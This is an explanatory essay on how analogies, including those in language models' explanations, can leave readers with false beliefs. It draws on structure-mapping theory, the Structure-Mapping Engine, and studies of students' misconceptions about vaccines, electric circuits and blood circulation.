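# Misleading analogies in language models' explanations

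## How can an analogy leave a reader with a false belief?

An analogy explains one thing by comparing it with another that works in a similar way. Teachers, textbook writers and journalists depend on analogies, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which often use them when asked to explain something unfamiliar. For example, a teacher may compare an electric circuit to a plumbing system, with voltage in the place of water pressure, so that students who have never thought about voltage can begin to reason about it from what they know of pipes. But some of what they know about pipes doesn't hold for circuits. Because water runs out of a cut pipe, students may conclude that electricity leaks from a cut wire, though nobody told them this and the current actually stops.

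*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as a similarity of relations. The parts of one thing relate to one another in the same way as the parts of the other, though the parts themselves may look nothing alike. The familiar thing is the source (some papers write "base"), and the less familiar thing being explained is the target. The mapping is the set of correspondences between the parts and relations of the source and those of the target. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) gives an example common in biology classrooms, where a restaurant kitchen is the source and a living cell is the target. Cooks correspond to ribosomes, the structures in a cell that build proteins, and dishes correspond to the proteins. Cooks and ribosomes match because cooks prepare dishes and ribosomes produce proteins, even though a cook does not look like a ribosome.

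An analogy lets a reader infer things that the writer never mentioned, which is a large part of the reason for using one. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, describe a comparison between carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and water in a bathtub, with emissions as the tap and removal as the drain. A reader can correctly infer that the level will keep rising as long as more comes in than goes out. But the reader may also infer that a change in emissions affects the atmosphere fairly quickly, as turning a tap affects the level in a bath, when Gentner and Smith point out that the effect takes several decades to show.

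An invited inference is a claim about the target that the analogy suggests, whether or not the text states it. Psychologists call this a "candidate inference". An invited inference that is untrue of the target is a false inference. Both conclusions from the bathtub analogy come from the same mapping and the same kind of reasoning, so the reasoning alone doesn't show which one is sound. A reader needs some knowledge of the atmosphere to tell them apart, and readers who have that knowledge have less need for the analogy.

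### The wanted poster

The following example is constructed. Someone asks a language model how vaccines work, and the model answers:

> A vaccine shows your immune system a wanted poster of a virus. If the virus turns up later, your immune system recognises it and reacts faster than it would have without the poster.

A poster works only while it is on the wall, so the reader concludes that the protection ends once the body has cleared away what was injected.

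The analogy itself is respectable. De Smet, Nation and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Vaccine Action with an Analogy*, built a lesson for primary-school children around it. The virus is a robber, the immune system is a superhero, and the vaccine is a "most wanted" poster that helps the superhero recognize the robber. They considered where the analogy might mislead. Most vaccines in current use contain only a small piece of a virus, such as a protein, and cannot cause the infection, just as a poster cannot steal anything. De Smet and colleagues also use the fact that a poster doesn't catch the robber to counter the common belief that a vaccine kills the virus directly. The lesson's main messages do not include how long protection lasts.

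Set out in full, the mapping in the constructed example looks like this:

| In the source | In the target | Where the correspondence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The wanted robber | The virus | The explanation |
| Whoever reads the poster | The immune system | The explanation |
| The poster | The piece of virus in the vaccine | The explanation |
| Recognising the robber later | Recognising the virus later | The explanation |
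| The poster staying on the wall | The vaccine material staying in the body | The reader, who draws a false inference from it |
| (nothing) | New memory cells that outlast the vaccine material | Nobody: this is an omission |

The problem is in the last two rows. *Perspectives on the Development of Immune Memory Associated with Vaccination* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that certain white blood cells respond to an antigen, the piece of a germ that they recognise, by multiplying and maturing into new kinds of cell. Some of the new cells deal with the immediate threat. Others are memory cells, whose protection can last for years to decades after the antigen has gone.

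Protection does not always last that long. UCLA Health's *Why do vaccines require boosters?* contrasts the measles vaccine, which gives lifelong immunity after two childhood doses, with the combined tetanus, diphtheria and pertussis shot, which needs a booster every ten years. According to *Molecular ingredients of an immunogen for long-lasting IgG*, nobody has yet worked out the rules that determine how long a vaccine's protection will last. A second reader could instead conclude from the same two sentences that protection is permanent, because the model never mentioned anyone taking the poster down. That is about right for measles but wrong for tetanus, and a person who believes it may skip a booster.

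The first reader's false belief comes from a reasonable reading of the analogy. The model's answer does not mention memory cells, and the most natural reading is that the poster stands for the contents of the injection, which is also the mapping De Smet and colleagues teach. If the poster stood for the memory cells instead, "protection lasts as long as the poster hangs" would be close to the truth.

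### A false statement, a false inference and an omission

If the model had written that the vaccine hunts down the virus and destroys it, that sentence would be false. Anyone could point to it, and correcting it would remove the error.

A reader could wrongly infer from the wanted-poster analogy that protection ends when the vaccine material clears. The text never states this, so it has no sentence to correct. To prevent the inference, the writer would have to add a caveat, such as that the immune system remembers the face after the poster comes down, or choose a different analogy.

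In an omission, an important feature of the target has no counterpart in the source, so the reader doesn't learn about it. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) calls these features "missing properties" and distinguishes them from cases where a learner extends the source too far. The vaccine example omits memory cells. A poster's readers exist before it goes up and remain the same people afterwards, so nothing in the analogy corresponds to the new cells that the body makes in response to a vaccine. A reader who has never heard of memory cells may have no false belief about them.

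When an analogy leaves out a fact, readers can infer something false in its place. Neither reader of the wanted-poster analogy had any information about how long protection lasts, so both relied on what they knew about posters.

Leaving things out of an analogy is not always a fault. Gray and Holyoak defend comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen as a deliberate simplification that puts the most important relations in front of the student, though they concede that kitchens do not reproduce by splitting in two and that nothing in a kitchen captures how a cell regulates which of its genes are active. Which relations are important depends on what the reader wants to know. A child learning that a vaccine is not the disease does not need to know about memory cells yet, but an adult deciding whether to have a booster does. The same two sentences about a poster could therefore be adequate for the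 child and misleading for the adult.

### Why a check of each sentence can miss the problem

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes "decompose-then-verify" as a now typical way to check long texts. Software splits the text into short claims and tests each one independently. In *MedScore* (2025), which deals with medical answers, a language model breaks a single sentence into separate facts, and a second step checks each fact against a reference.

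It is easy to run the vaccine answer through this procedure by hand. It gives roughly the following claims:

- a vaccine gives the immune system information about what a virus looks like;
- the immune system recognises that virus if it meets it later;
- the reaction is then faster than it would have been without the vaccine.

All of these claims are true. The only other item is the comparison, "a vaccine is like a wanted poster," and a checker can't confirm or refute it with a medical reference work. The answer gets a perfect score whether the checker passes the comparison or drops it. The claim that protection ends when the vaccine material clears isn't on the list, because the reader inferred it from the comparison.

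In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) describe the general problem for fact-checking systems that rely on formal logic. They call content misleading when it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. One of their examples is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers typically infer that the fight came first, and often that it contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence would still be true, but what readers inferred would be false. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treat this as a limit on those methods and note that splitting up a text can preserve its truth without preserving what it implies.

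Chan and colleagues focus mostly on small words such as "and", "or" and "if", where the unstated meaning follows fairly regular patterns. Analogies look harder to check, because what a reader adds to "wanted poster" depends on what that reader knows about posters, which isn't in the text. A checker would have to guess what readers are likely to add, then test those additions against the facts about vaccines.

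Checking an explanation sentence by sentence misses omissions, because a list of the claims in a text does not include the ones it leaves out. To find what an explanation of vaccines omits, someone has to decide what an adequate one would cover and compare the two. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) similarly criticizes research on misleading news for mainly looking for incorrect content, even though a preview can change a reader's impression by leaving out essential background. Sentence checks are still useful because they would catch false claims, such as the claim that a vaccine hunts down the virus.

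### Explaining, arguing and neighbouring devices

Some analogies explain and others serve as evidence, as Liao (2024) notes in *The Distinctiveness Problem of Analogical Arguments*. An explanatory analogy helps someone understand the target, while an argumentative analogy offers known similarities as a reason to believe in a further one. The same passage can do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* cites Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have living creatures because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. According to *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, a speaker who is explaining presumes general agreement about the claim, while one who is arguing presumes actual or possible disagreement.

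A reader can also turn an explanation into an argument without anyone intending it. The model used the poster to explain how a vaccine works. The reader then used it as evidence about how long a vaccine works, reasoning that a poster stops working when it comes down and a vaccine is like a poster, so a vaccine stops working when it leaves the body. This is a poor argument from analogy, but nobody had the chance to object because it was never stated. Logicians' tests for arguments from analogy are therefore relevant to explanations too.

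An example belongs to the class it illustrates, as the measles vaccine does, whereas an analogy likens a vaccine to something outside that class, such as a wanted poster. A metaphor speaks of one thing as if it were another ("the soldiers of the immune system") and usually leaves the comparison unexplained. Gentner (1981), in *Are Scientific Analogies Metaphors*, treats both complex metaphors and analogies as mappings between domains, so there is no reason to think metaphors can't also leave a reader with a false belief.

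### Why language models matter here

A language model's explanations are fluent, and nothing in the prose shows where an analogy stops holding. The model also writes each explanation on request for one reader, so a particular analogy may appear in only one conversation. Editors review a textbook analogy, and teachers who use it in many classrooms can learn what pupils get wrong about it, but usually no teacher sees the chatbot's version. Gray and Holyoak defend imperfect analogies on the condition that the instructor recognises their shortcomings. A reader alone with a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, but has little reason to if the matter already seems clear.

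This raises several questions. Which facts about a source do readers carry over to the target? Structure-mapping theory in psychology tries to predict this. What false beliefs have analogies left in science students? Do readers notice false inferences on their own, and does a warning help? When does an analogy give good reason to believe its conclusion? How often do language models' analogies mislead, and why? Can an explanation be dishonest if every sentence in it is true? Can human raters or software reliably detect a misleading analogy, and what criteria should they use?

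## Which claims does an analogy invite?

People use the bathtub analogy to draw conclusions about rising carbon dioxide, but nobody concludes from it that bubble bath would make the atmosphere more enjoyable. Gentner and Smith use this absurd inference to show that people carry over only part of what they know about the source of an analogy. Which part they carry over matters for misleading analogies, because a false inference does harm only if readers draw it.

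The standard account is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. It predicts fairly well which inferences people will draw from an analogy, but not which are true.

### Objects, attributes and relations

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) describes a person's knowledge of a situation as a set of objects, attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in ATTRACTS(sun, planet). The word in capitals names the attribute or relation, and the brackets contain its arguments, the things it applies to. A higher-order relation connects statements instead of objects. For example, CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)] means that the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it.

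According to Gentner, people who interpret an analogy drop the objects' attributes and try to keep the relations between the objects. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

Dedre Gentner's comparison of a battery with a reservoir works because both store energy and release it to power something, and it would be no better if both were cylindrical.

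Systematicity explains a puzzle about the comparison between an atom and the solar system. People take from it that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than a planet. The sun is also hotter than a planet, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is hotter than the electron. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system with distance, force and motion, and temperature does not. For the sun and a planet, the system is:

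```
F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R²
  = m(planet) × a(planet) = m(sun) × a(sun)
```

F is the force of gravity, G a constant, m mass, a acceleration and R the distance between the two bodies. Changing one of these quantities changes others. If the planet had more mass than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. The atom has a matching system, in which electric charges (q) replace the masses in the first line:

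```
F = −q(nucleus) × q(electron) / R²
  = m(electron) × a(electron) = m(nucleus) × a(nucleus)
```

Readers don't have to know these equations. Gentner assumes that a vague sense that force, mass and motion hang together is often enough.

Her early evidence came from asking people to write what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. They wrote mostly about relations, although they mentioned attributes more when they described the objects separately. They also rated highest the analogies for which they had written the most about relations.

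### The Structure-Mapping Engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a computer program that implements the theory. The program takes two descriptions in the notation above and produces one or more mappings, each with a score and any inferences that follow from it. The constructed example below uses an atom with two electrons, such as helium, because Gentner's own example, hydrogen, has only one.

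Suppose a reader knows this about the solar system:

```
YELLOW(sun)
HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet1)
MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet1)
CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet1), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet1, sun)]
CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet2), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet2, sun)]
WEAKENS-WITH[ATTRACTS(sun, planet1), DISTANCE(sun, planet1)]
PRODUCES{gravity, AND[ATTRACTS(sun, planet1),
                      ATTRACTS(sun, planet2),
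                      ATTRACTS(planet1, planet2)]}
```

An explanation has told the same reader this about the atom:

```
MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(nucleus, electron1)
ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron1)
ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron2)
REVOLVES-AROUND(electron1, nucleus)
REVOLVES-AROUND(electron2, nucleus)
```

The program begins with local matches, pairing any two statements that use the same relation. ATTRACTS(sun, planet1) pairs with ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron1) and ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron2). ATTRACTS(planet1, planet2) also pairs with both atom statements. Those two matches look unpromising, but the program keeps every match at this stage. YELLOW and HOTTER-THAN have no match in the atom.

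It then applies two constraints. One-to-one correspondence means that each item in the source matches at most one item in the target, and vice versa. Parallel connectivity means that when two statements match, their arguments must match as well. If ATTRACTS(planet1, planet2) matches ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron1), planet 1 must correspond to the nucleus. One-to-one correspondence then keeps this match out of any mapping in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus.

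Next the program merges compatible pairs into the largest consistent sets it can build. The best set here matches the sun with the nucleus, planet 1 with electron 1 and planet 2 with electron 2.

The program then looks for source statements that connect to the matched ones but have no counterpart in the target. It copies each statement across, replacing the source objects with the corresponding target objects. These copies are the candidate inferences. Gravity has no counterpart in the atom, so the program either carries it over unchanged or posits an unknown thing in its place.

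Several mappings usually remain, and the program scores each one. It gives a match between two identical relations 0.5 units of evidence, and it adds 80% of every match's evidence to the matches between its arguments. Matches deep inside a connected system therefore receive more evidence than isolated ones, which is how the program implements systematicity.

Falkenhainer and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an analogy whose source is water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and whose target is heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The mapping that matches pressure with temperature scores 5.99, one that matches the diameters of the containers with temperature scores 3.94, and one that only matches water with coffee, because both are liquids with flat tops, scores 2.44. Only the first mapping produces an inference, which is the true claim that the difference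 in temperature causes the heat to flow.

### True and false inferences from one mapping

The atom example is less tidy. The program would project all of the following:

| Inference about the atom | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The nucleus's attraction causes the electrons to revolve around it | Partly. The attraction does hold the electrons in the atom, but physicists no longer think that they follow orbits |
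| The attraction weakens with distance | Yes |
| The electrons attract each other | No, they repel each other |
| Gravity produces these attractions | No, the force is electric |

*Constraints on Analogical Inference* (Markman, 1997) gives the inference about gravity as an example of a testable prediction that may turn out to be wrong.

The equations show why the electrons behave differently from the planets. Masses are always positive, so any two bodies in the solar system attract each other. Charges can be positive or negative. The nucleus is positive and the electron is negative, so the minus sign in the atom's equation makes the force between them positive, which means they attract. For two electrons, the same equation gives a negative force, which means they repel.

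A reader who follows the systematicity principle leaves out "the nucleus is yellow" but may still wrongly accept "the electrons attract each other". The planets' attraction for each other belongs to the same structure as the sun's attraction for the planets, so it is the kind of fact people prefer to carry over from the solar system to the atom.

The program wouldn't catch the error even if someone added REPELS(electron1, electron2) to its description of the atom. It discards an inference that reverses a relation already in the target, such as "the planet has more mass than the sun" when the target says the sun has more mass than the planet, but it has no rule that attracting and repelling exclude each other. Falkenhainer and colleagues call each inference "only a surmise" and leave the testing to other programs.

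Gentner deliberately separated the question of what an analogy implies from the question of whether the implication is plausible. A listener can understand "Man bites dog" without finding it likely. She argues that a theory should likewise derive an analogy's inferences without first asking whether they are plausible, because otherwise analogies could never convey anything new. This seems right, but it also allows conclusions that are new and wrong. Gentner (1980), in *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science*, had already noted that analogies can mislead scientists, as when people thought of chemical processes in terms of life processes such as putrefaction.

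The theory also accounts for the wanted poster. A poster on a wall helps people recognise the robber, and taking it down removes that help. The explanation maps recognition onto the immune system, so readers should carry over the link between the poster being up and the robber being recognised. They should ignore the colour of the paper because it has no such link to recognition.

### Why don't readers carry everything over?

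Psychologists call the question of which facts an analogy carries over the selection problem. *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1989; journal version 1991) illustrates it with plumbing and electricity. Greater pressure makes water flow faster. Water also reaches people all over a city, and it costs money. Each of these facts has a parallel in electricity, but an explanation of circuits needs only the one about pressure. The paper's answer is systematicity, the preference for facts that belong to a connected system of relations shared by both subjects.

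The psychologist Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that the claims people draw from an analogy depend on their goals. Gentner reports that he defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". On this view, someone solving a problem carries over whatever helps to solve it. Gentner's *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* cites a 1996 study by Spellman and Holyoak in which an analogy allowed two mappings and people chose the one whose inferences served their goals.

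A third proposal is that people carry over inferences that fit the target. Keane found in 1996 that people more readily made inferences that they could easily adapt to the target. Plausibility is closely related, since people may reject an inference that conflicts with what they know about the target.

These answers often agree because people's goals in solving problems usually concern causes, and so does systematicity. An adult deciding whether to have a booster wants to know how long a vaccine works, so Holyoak's theory also predicts that they will draw the false inference from the wanted poster. Holyoak and Thagard later combined goals and structure in a single theory.

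#### Experiments on systematicity

Clement and Gentner invented creatures and machines on fictional planets, so that nobody could rely on prior beliefs. In the source, the Tams grind minerals out of rock with their underbellies. When a Tam exhausts the minerals in one spot, it has to move, so it stops using its underbelly. The underbelly also adapts to one rock, so it can't function on a new one.

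The target described robots that gather data with probes. In one version, the robots exhaust the data in one place and have to move, and their delicate probes would not survive a flight to another planet. Participants used the analogy to make one new prediction about the robots, which could be that they stop using their probes or that the probes can't function on a new planet. Both predictions have a parallel among the Tams, but only the first has a matching cause. In a second version, only the other prediction had a matching cause, so the results couldn't be explained by participants preferring one prediction regardless of its cause.

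According to Markman, 53% of the predictions were the fact with the matching cause and 22% were the other fact. A control group chose either fact only 18% of the time.

Markman's participants imagined a dean who moves to a new college and uses experience from the old one to predict what will happen. For example, the members of a department at the old college fought with each other and therefore avoided their offices. Participants learned only that the members of a department at the new college fought. A "matching" inference completes the causal story from the old college. An "unmatched" inference takes some other fact from the old college, and the remaining inferences have no basis in the descriptions of it. The table gives the average number of inferences per question.

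| Experiment | People analysed | Matching | Unmatched | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: short causal stories | 32 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 2: longer stories, two for each cause | 60 | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3: stories with similar or opposite outcomes | 47 | 1.45 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3a: the same, with the source taken away | 78 | 1.41 | 0.36 | 1.02 |

The preference is stronger than the first row suggests. Each question in that experiment offered one matching fact and five unmatched ones, so people choosing at random would have produced five times as many unmatched inferences. Markman also designed the materials so that one department could correspond to several others. People noticed the competing correspondences, but no one in any of the four experiments mixed them within a single inference, which supports one-to-one correspondence.

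Participants also often added predictions of their own (last column), for example that a quarrelling department would have trouble hiring. Systematicity does not cover these predictions, and an evaluator who looks only at the source would miss them.

One question in the first experiment did not fit the pattern. When participants predicted what would follow from a department's small size, they made as many unmatched inferences as matching ones (17 of each). Many predicted oversubscribed courses, which in the story resulted from excellent teaching. In one of the two groups, 11 of 16 people had already given the small faculty as the cause in a quiz about the old college. They seem to have filled in a sensible cause while reading and then reasoned from their own version of the story.

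#### Structure against plausibility

The fictional planets and colleges in these experiments keep people from relying on real-world knowledge, so the experiments can't show what happens when an inference sounds wrong. *Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference* (Smith and Gentner, 2010) tested this with two groups of 19 students. In one source story, a boy kicks the base of a sandcastle and it crumbles. In the target, either a wrecking ball or a tennis ball hits a building's foundation, and the building either comes down or stays up. A collapse completes the analogy in both cases, but it is absurd for the tennis ball.

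The first group rated whether each conclusion followed from the analogy. Among the conclusions that completed the analogy, they accepted 89% of the plausible ones but only 50% of the implausible ones. They accepted 9% of the conclusions that didn't complete it. The second group had clearer instructions to ignore whether the conclusion could be true. They accepted 91% of the conclusions that completed the analogy and 12% of those that didn't, and plausibility made no difference.

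Both groups also rated each analogy from 1 to 7. Analogies that led to a plausible conclusion by the right structure averaged 5.05, and those that led to an implausible one averaged 2.91. So people can tell what an analogy implies even when they don't believe it, and they rate the analogy lower for implying something implausible.

That result is reassuring for tennis balls, because everyone knows how they affect buildings. Someone who has just asked how vaccines work has no comparable knowledge of immune memory, so "protection ends when the material clears" does not sound absurd to them. The students also judged conclusions that the researchers had written, and Smith and Gentner acknowledge that their materials may have been too simple to prompt serious reasoning about content. The study did not test whether readers later mistake an inference for something they read.

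### Evaluating an inference after projection

If mapping doesn't separate true inferences from false ones, people have to do so afterwards. Myers and Gentner (2017), in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*, defend this two-step account against Lee and Holyoak, who argue that analogies about causes need their own theory. In two experiments, relational matching explained people's inferences even when the causes prevented an effect instead of producing one. Myers and Gentner conclude that mapping supplies candidate inferences, which people can then reason about using what they know of the target.

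Gentner says that people judge whether an inference from an analogy is structurally sound, whether it is true, and whether it is relevant to their goals. An inference may be true, false or indeterminate in the target, and for a reader new to the subject, many will be indeterminate. She adds that relevance may count for more than truth where people know little or disagree about the facts, as in politics.

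*Towards a Computational Model of Evaluating and Using Analogical Inferences* (Forbus, Gentner and Wu, 1997) extends the computer model to cover part of this stage. It proposes ways to evaluate each inference by its structure, because people seem to use structure when they judge how plausible an analogical argument is. It also represents the correspondences and mappings as information that a program can reason about. The paper tries the model on several examples, including checking the validity of a mental model and a prototype coach for educational software.

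The atom example shows why both parts are necessary. "The electrons attract each other" fits the structure well, so an evaluation of structure alone gives little reason to reject it. A program that can reason about its own mapping could also identify that the inference depends on treating electrons as planets with respect to attraction. If the program also had the fact that like charges repel, it could reject that step and keep the rest of the analogy. Without that fact, it would be in the same position as the novice reader.

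### Who writes the descriptions?

The main objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine is that researchers write its input by hand. They have to decide which facts about the solar system to include, which relations to name and how to connect them. Making those decisions may be harder than finding the analogy afterwards.

Small choices in how a description is written can change the result. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that RED(block) and COLOR(block) = RED are logically equivalent, but the program treats them differently because only the first is an attribute. Markman acknowledges that he designed the descriptions in his simulation to bring out the program features he wanted to demonstrate, and that his participants' own representations were probably much more complex.

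The constructed atom example has the same weakness. The program projects the false claim that electrons attract each other only because the description groups all the attractions under gravity. If the description listed "planet 1 attracts planet 2" separately, the program would not project it.

Falkenhainer and colleagues recognized this danger, writing that if they adjusted the program's rules for every example, they would have at best a series of "wind-up toys". They therefore used the same fixed sets of rules in all their simulations of human thinking, and they had run the program on over 40 examples by 1989. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) add that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold across a surprisingly wide range of mental processes. The experiments also address this danger, since their participants read ordinary prose and formed their own representations.

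This is good evidence that people prefer connected systems. It's still hard to predict what a particular reader will infer, because fixed rules need a description to work on. Gentner intends that description to reflect how a person thinks about the source, and people think about it differently. A reader who has never learned that planets attract each other can't wrongly conclude from the analogy that electrons do too. A reader who knows more astronomy, but no more about atoms, is more likely to make that mistake.

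## What false beliefs have analogies produced in science students?

*Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) examined what students come to believe about a real subject, electricity. The experiments on systematicity can't show this because they used invented creatures and colleges. Some people picture an electric current as water flowing through pipes, and others as a crowd of moving objects, such as cars on a highway, squeezing through a passage.

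Gentner and Gentner wanted to know whether people reason with these analogies or only borrow words from them. Someone who says that electricity "flows" may not have used the analogy to reach an answer. But if people do reason from analogies, those who use different ones should get different problems wrong.

### Water, crowds and circuits

The problems began with a circuit of one battery and one resistor, a component that restricts the current. Participants had to say how the current would change with two batteries or two resistors, connected either in series (one after the other on a single path) or in parallel (on side-by-side paths).

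| Circuit | Current, compared with the simple circuit | Reasoning from water | Reasoning from a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Higher | Two reservoirs, one on top of the other, make the water twice as high, so more flows | More pushing, so more people get through |
| Two batteries in parallel | The same | Two reservoirs side by side make the water no higher, so the flow is the same | No obvious counterpart |
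| Two resistors in series | Lower | Two obstacles, so less flows | Two gates in a row, so fewer people get through |
| Two resistors in parallel | Higher | Two obstacles, so less flows (wrong) | Two gates side by side, so more people get through |

One interviewee first compared electric current to flowing water and wrongly predicted less current through parallel resistors, because the split pipe "just functions as one big pipe of some obscure description". The experimenter then suggested comparing current to a moving crowd. The interviewee pictured two gates, said that twice as many people could get through, and reached the right answer.

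In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science answered the four problems and then reported how they had thought about each one. Gentner and Gentner analysed only the students who had used the same analogy throughout, and they excluded those who thought of water but misunderstood reservoirs. That left seven students who thought of water and eight who thought of crowds. The water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the reverse.

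A difference in overall physics ability would not easily explain that pattern, because each group did better on a different component. But the sample was only 15 students, and they had chosen their own pictures. Gentner and Gentner also report the effect as significant at the 5% level with F(1,13) = 4.53, which is slightly below the 4.67 that standard tables require.

In the second experiment, eighteen students each read a page that explained circuits as either water driven by a pump, water from a reservoir, or a crowd of mice running a course while a loudspeaker shouts encouragement. The mouse analogy helped with parallel resistors. In that group, 93% of answers put the current at least as high as with one resistor, compared with 63% in the two water groups combined. This scoring was lenient because it accepted "the same" as well as the right answer, "higher". On a stricter task, the figures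 were 71% for the mouse group, 50% for the pump group and 40% for the reservoir group. Each group had only five to seven people, so differences of that size could easily be chance.

The prediction that reservoirs would make parallel batteries easy failed. Only 40% of the reservoir group's answers about the batteries' voltage were right, compared with 64% for the mice group and 33% for the pump group. On the stricter task, the mice group did significantly better than both water groups.

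Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason when they tested what the students knew about the analogies' sources. The reservoir group scored only 35% on questions about water flow in combined systems. Many people they interviewed later thought water flows strongly near its source and weakens as it travels through the pipes, dropping sharply at any narrow point. People believed the same about electric current, though the current in a simple loop is equal everywhere.

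So a reader who misunderstands the source of an analogy can form a false belief even when they map it correctly onto the target. For this reason, Gray and Holyoak say that learners must first understand why the source behaves as it does.

Gentner and Gentner's other explanation for the weak result is that one page may not persuade people to give up the picture they already have. Someone who asks a chatbot about circuits also gets about a page, so the second experiment is the closer parallel. It suggests that a single short analogy may influence a reader's beliefs less than a picture they have held for years.

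### Eight kinds of error among medical students

Spiro and colleagues held open-ended discussions with medical students, who had been learning their subject for much longer and had already taken courses on the relevant topics. They sorted the errors they traced to analogies into eight kinds.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Students know that the source and target differ in some way, but keep conclusions that depend on their being alike | They know that blood vessels stretch, but reason about blood flow as if it were in rigid pipes |
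| The source has no counterpart for an important feature, so students leave it out | Water pressure in a house is steady, so they overlook how each heartbeat accelerates the blood |
| Students give the target a feature that only the source has | A single muscle fibre weakens when it stretches too far, so they assume that a very full heart does too |
| Students assume that some less noticeable feature is the same in both | The muscles that move the limbs always work at full activation, so they forget that activation varies in heart muscle |
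| The analogy describes how something looks but not why, so students supply a cause | A failing heart looks like a saggy balloon, so they conclude that stretching made it fail |
| The analogy is at the wrong scale | Small soap bubbles empty into larger ones but air sacs in the lungs don't, and the reason lies in the fluid of the bubble's wall, which is too fine a detail for the usual picture of bubbles |
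| Students take a technical term in its everyday sense | "Compliance" means a vessel's stretchiness, but they think of vessels surrendering to the blood or obeying the nerves |
| A teacher's loose choice of words suggests the wrong picture | "Run-off", for the period between heartbeats, suggests passive draining, when the elastic arteries are still pushing blood along |

The last two kinds come from single words, and Spiro and colleagues concede that these may be closer to metaphor than to analogy. The researchers include them because students reasoned from the picture each word suggested. An evaluator who looks only for explicit comparisons ("a vaccine is like a wanted poster") would miss a word such as "run-off".

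One analogy can also cause several kinds of error. A muscle contracts because many tiny arms inside its fibres pull on neighbouring strands, and teachers often compare these arms to the oars of a rowing crew. The comparison gives a good idea of the anatomy, but students could wrongly infer from it that the arms move in unison or can tangle. They could also miss that a fibre gets thinner as it lengthens, because nothing about a rowing crew corresponds to this.

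### Blood vessels as household pipes

Teachers commonly compare the circulation to household plumbing when they explain what opposes the flow of blood. The comparison works well for resistance, which depends mainly on how narrow a vessel is, but it leaves out two other effects. The heart pumps in beats, so it has to keep accelerating the blood. The vessels are stretchy, so blood moves in and out of the bulges in their walls. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, explain that both effects use some of the heart's energy without obstructing anything, which leaves less to move the blood forward. Physiologists call the total opposition from all three effects impedance.

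A simplified equation for a vessel that doesn't stretch shows what the plumbing comparison leaves out:

```
pressure difference = R × flow + L × (rate of change of flow)
```

R is the resistance, which rises with the blood's viscosity (thickness), and L is the inertance, which rises with the blood's density. The flow from an open household tap is steady, so its rate of change is zero and the second term disappears. Someone who knows only household plumbing has no reason to think the term exists.

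The students tended either to ignore the effects of vessel stretchiness and blood density or to treat them as resistance. They reasoned that stretchiness matters because a stretchy vessel can change its radius. They overlooked density or equated it with viscosity. Most of them had seen a complete account of impedance in their courses.

Spiro and colleagues emphasise that the students all knew that blood vessels stretch. Yet the students kept believing conclusions that are true only of rigid pipes under steady pressure. A reader can therefore reject the obviously false part of an analogy and still believe what follows from it.

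This makes such errors hard to detect. If an examiner asked whether blood vessels are rigid, every student would answer correctly. The examiner would have to ask about a consequence, for example whether denser blood would be harder to pump if its viscosity stayed the same. A simple caveat such as "unlike pipes, blood vessels stretch" might not help, since these students already knew that.

### The overstretched heart

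A muscle fibre pulls harder as it stretches, up to a point, and then gets weaker. A graph of its tension against its length therefore rises, levels off and then falls. Physiologists draw a similar graph for the whole heart, called the Starling curve, which plots how much blood the heart pumps against how full it was before the beat. This curve also rises and levels off, but in a living heart it doesn't fall, because physiological limits prevent the fibres from stretching that far.

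Many students think congestive heart failure happens because the heart gets too full. They believe its fibres overstretch and it pumps less, so more blood collects and stretches it further. According to Spiro and colleagues, this reverses cause and effect. The heart weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges because it is failing. The researchers found the same mistake among some physicians and in some popular medical textbooks.

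Structure-mapping theory predicts this kind of error. Students carry over the falling part of the fibre's curve because it belongs to the same connected system as the rising part.

Students mostly come up with this analogy themselves. They find it convincing because the two graphs look alike and the mechanism they have learned for the fibre's curve seems to explain the heart's as well. Patients with heart failure also have enlarged hearts, which fits the idea of overstretching.

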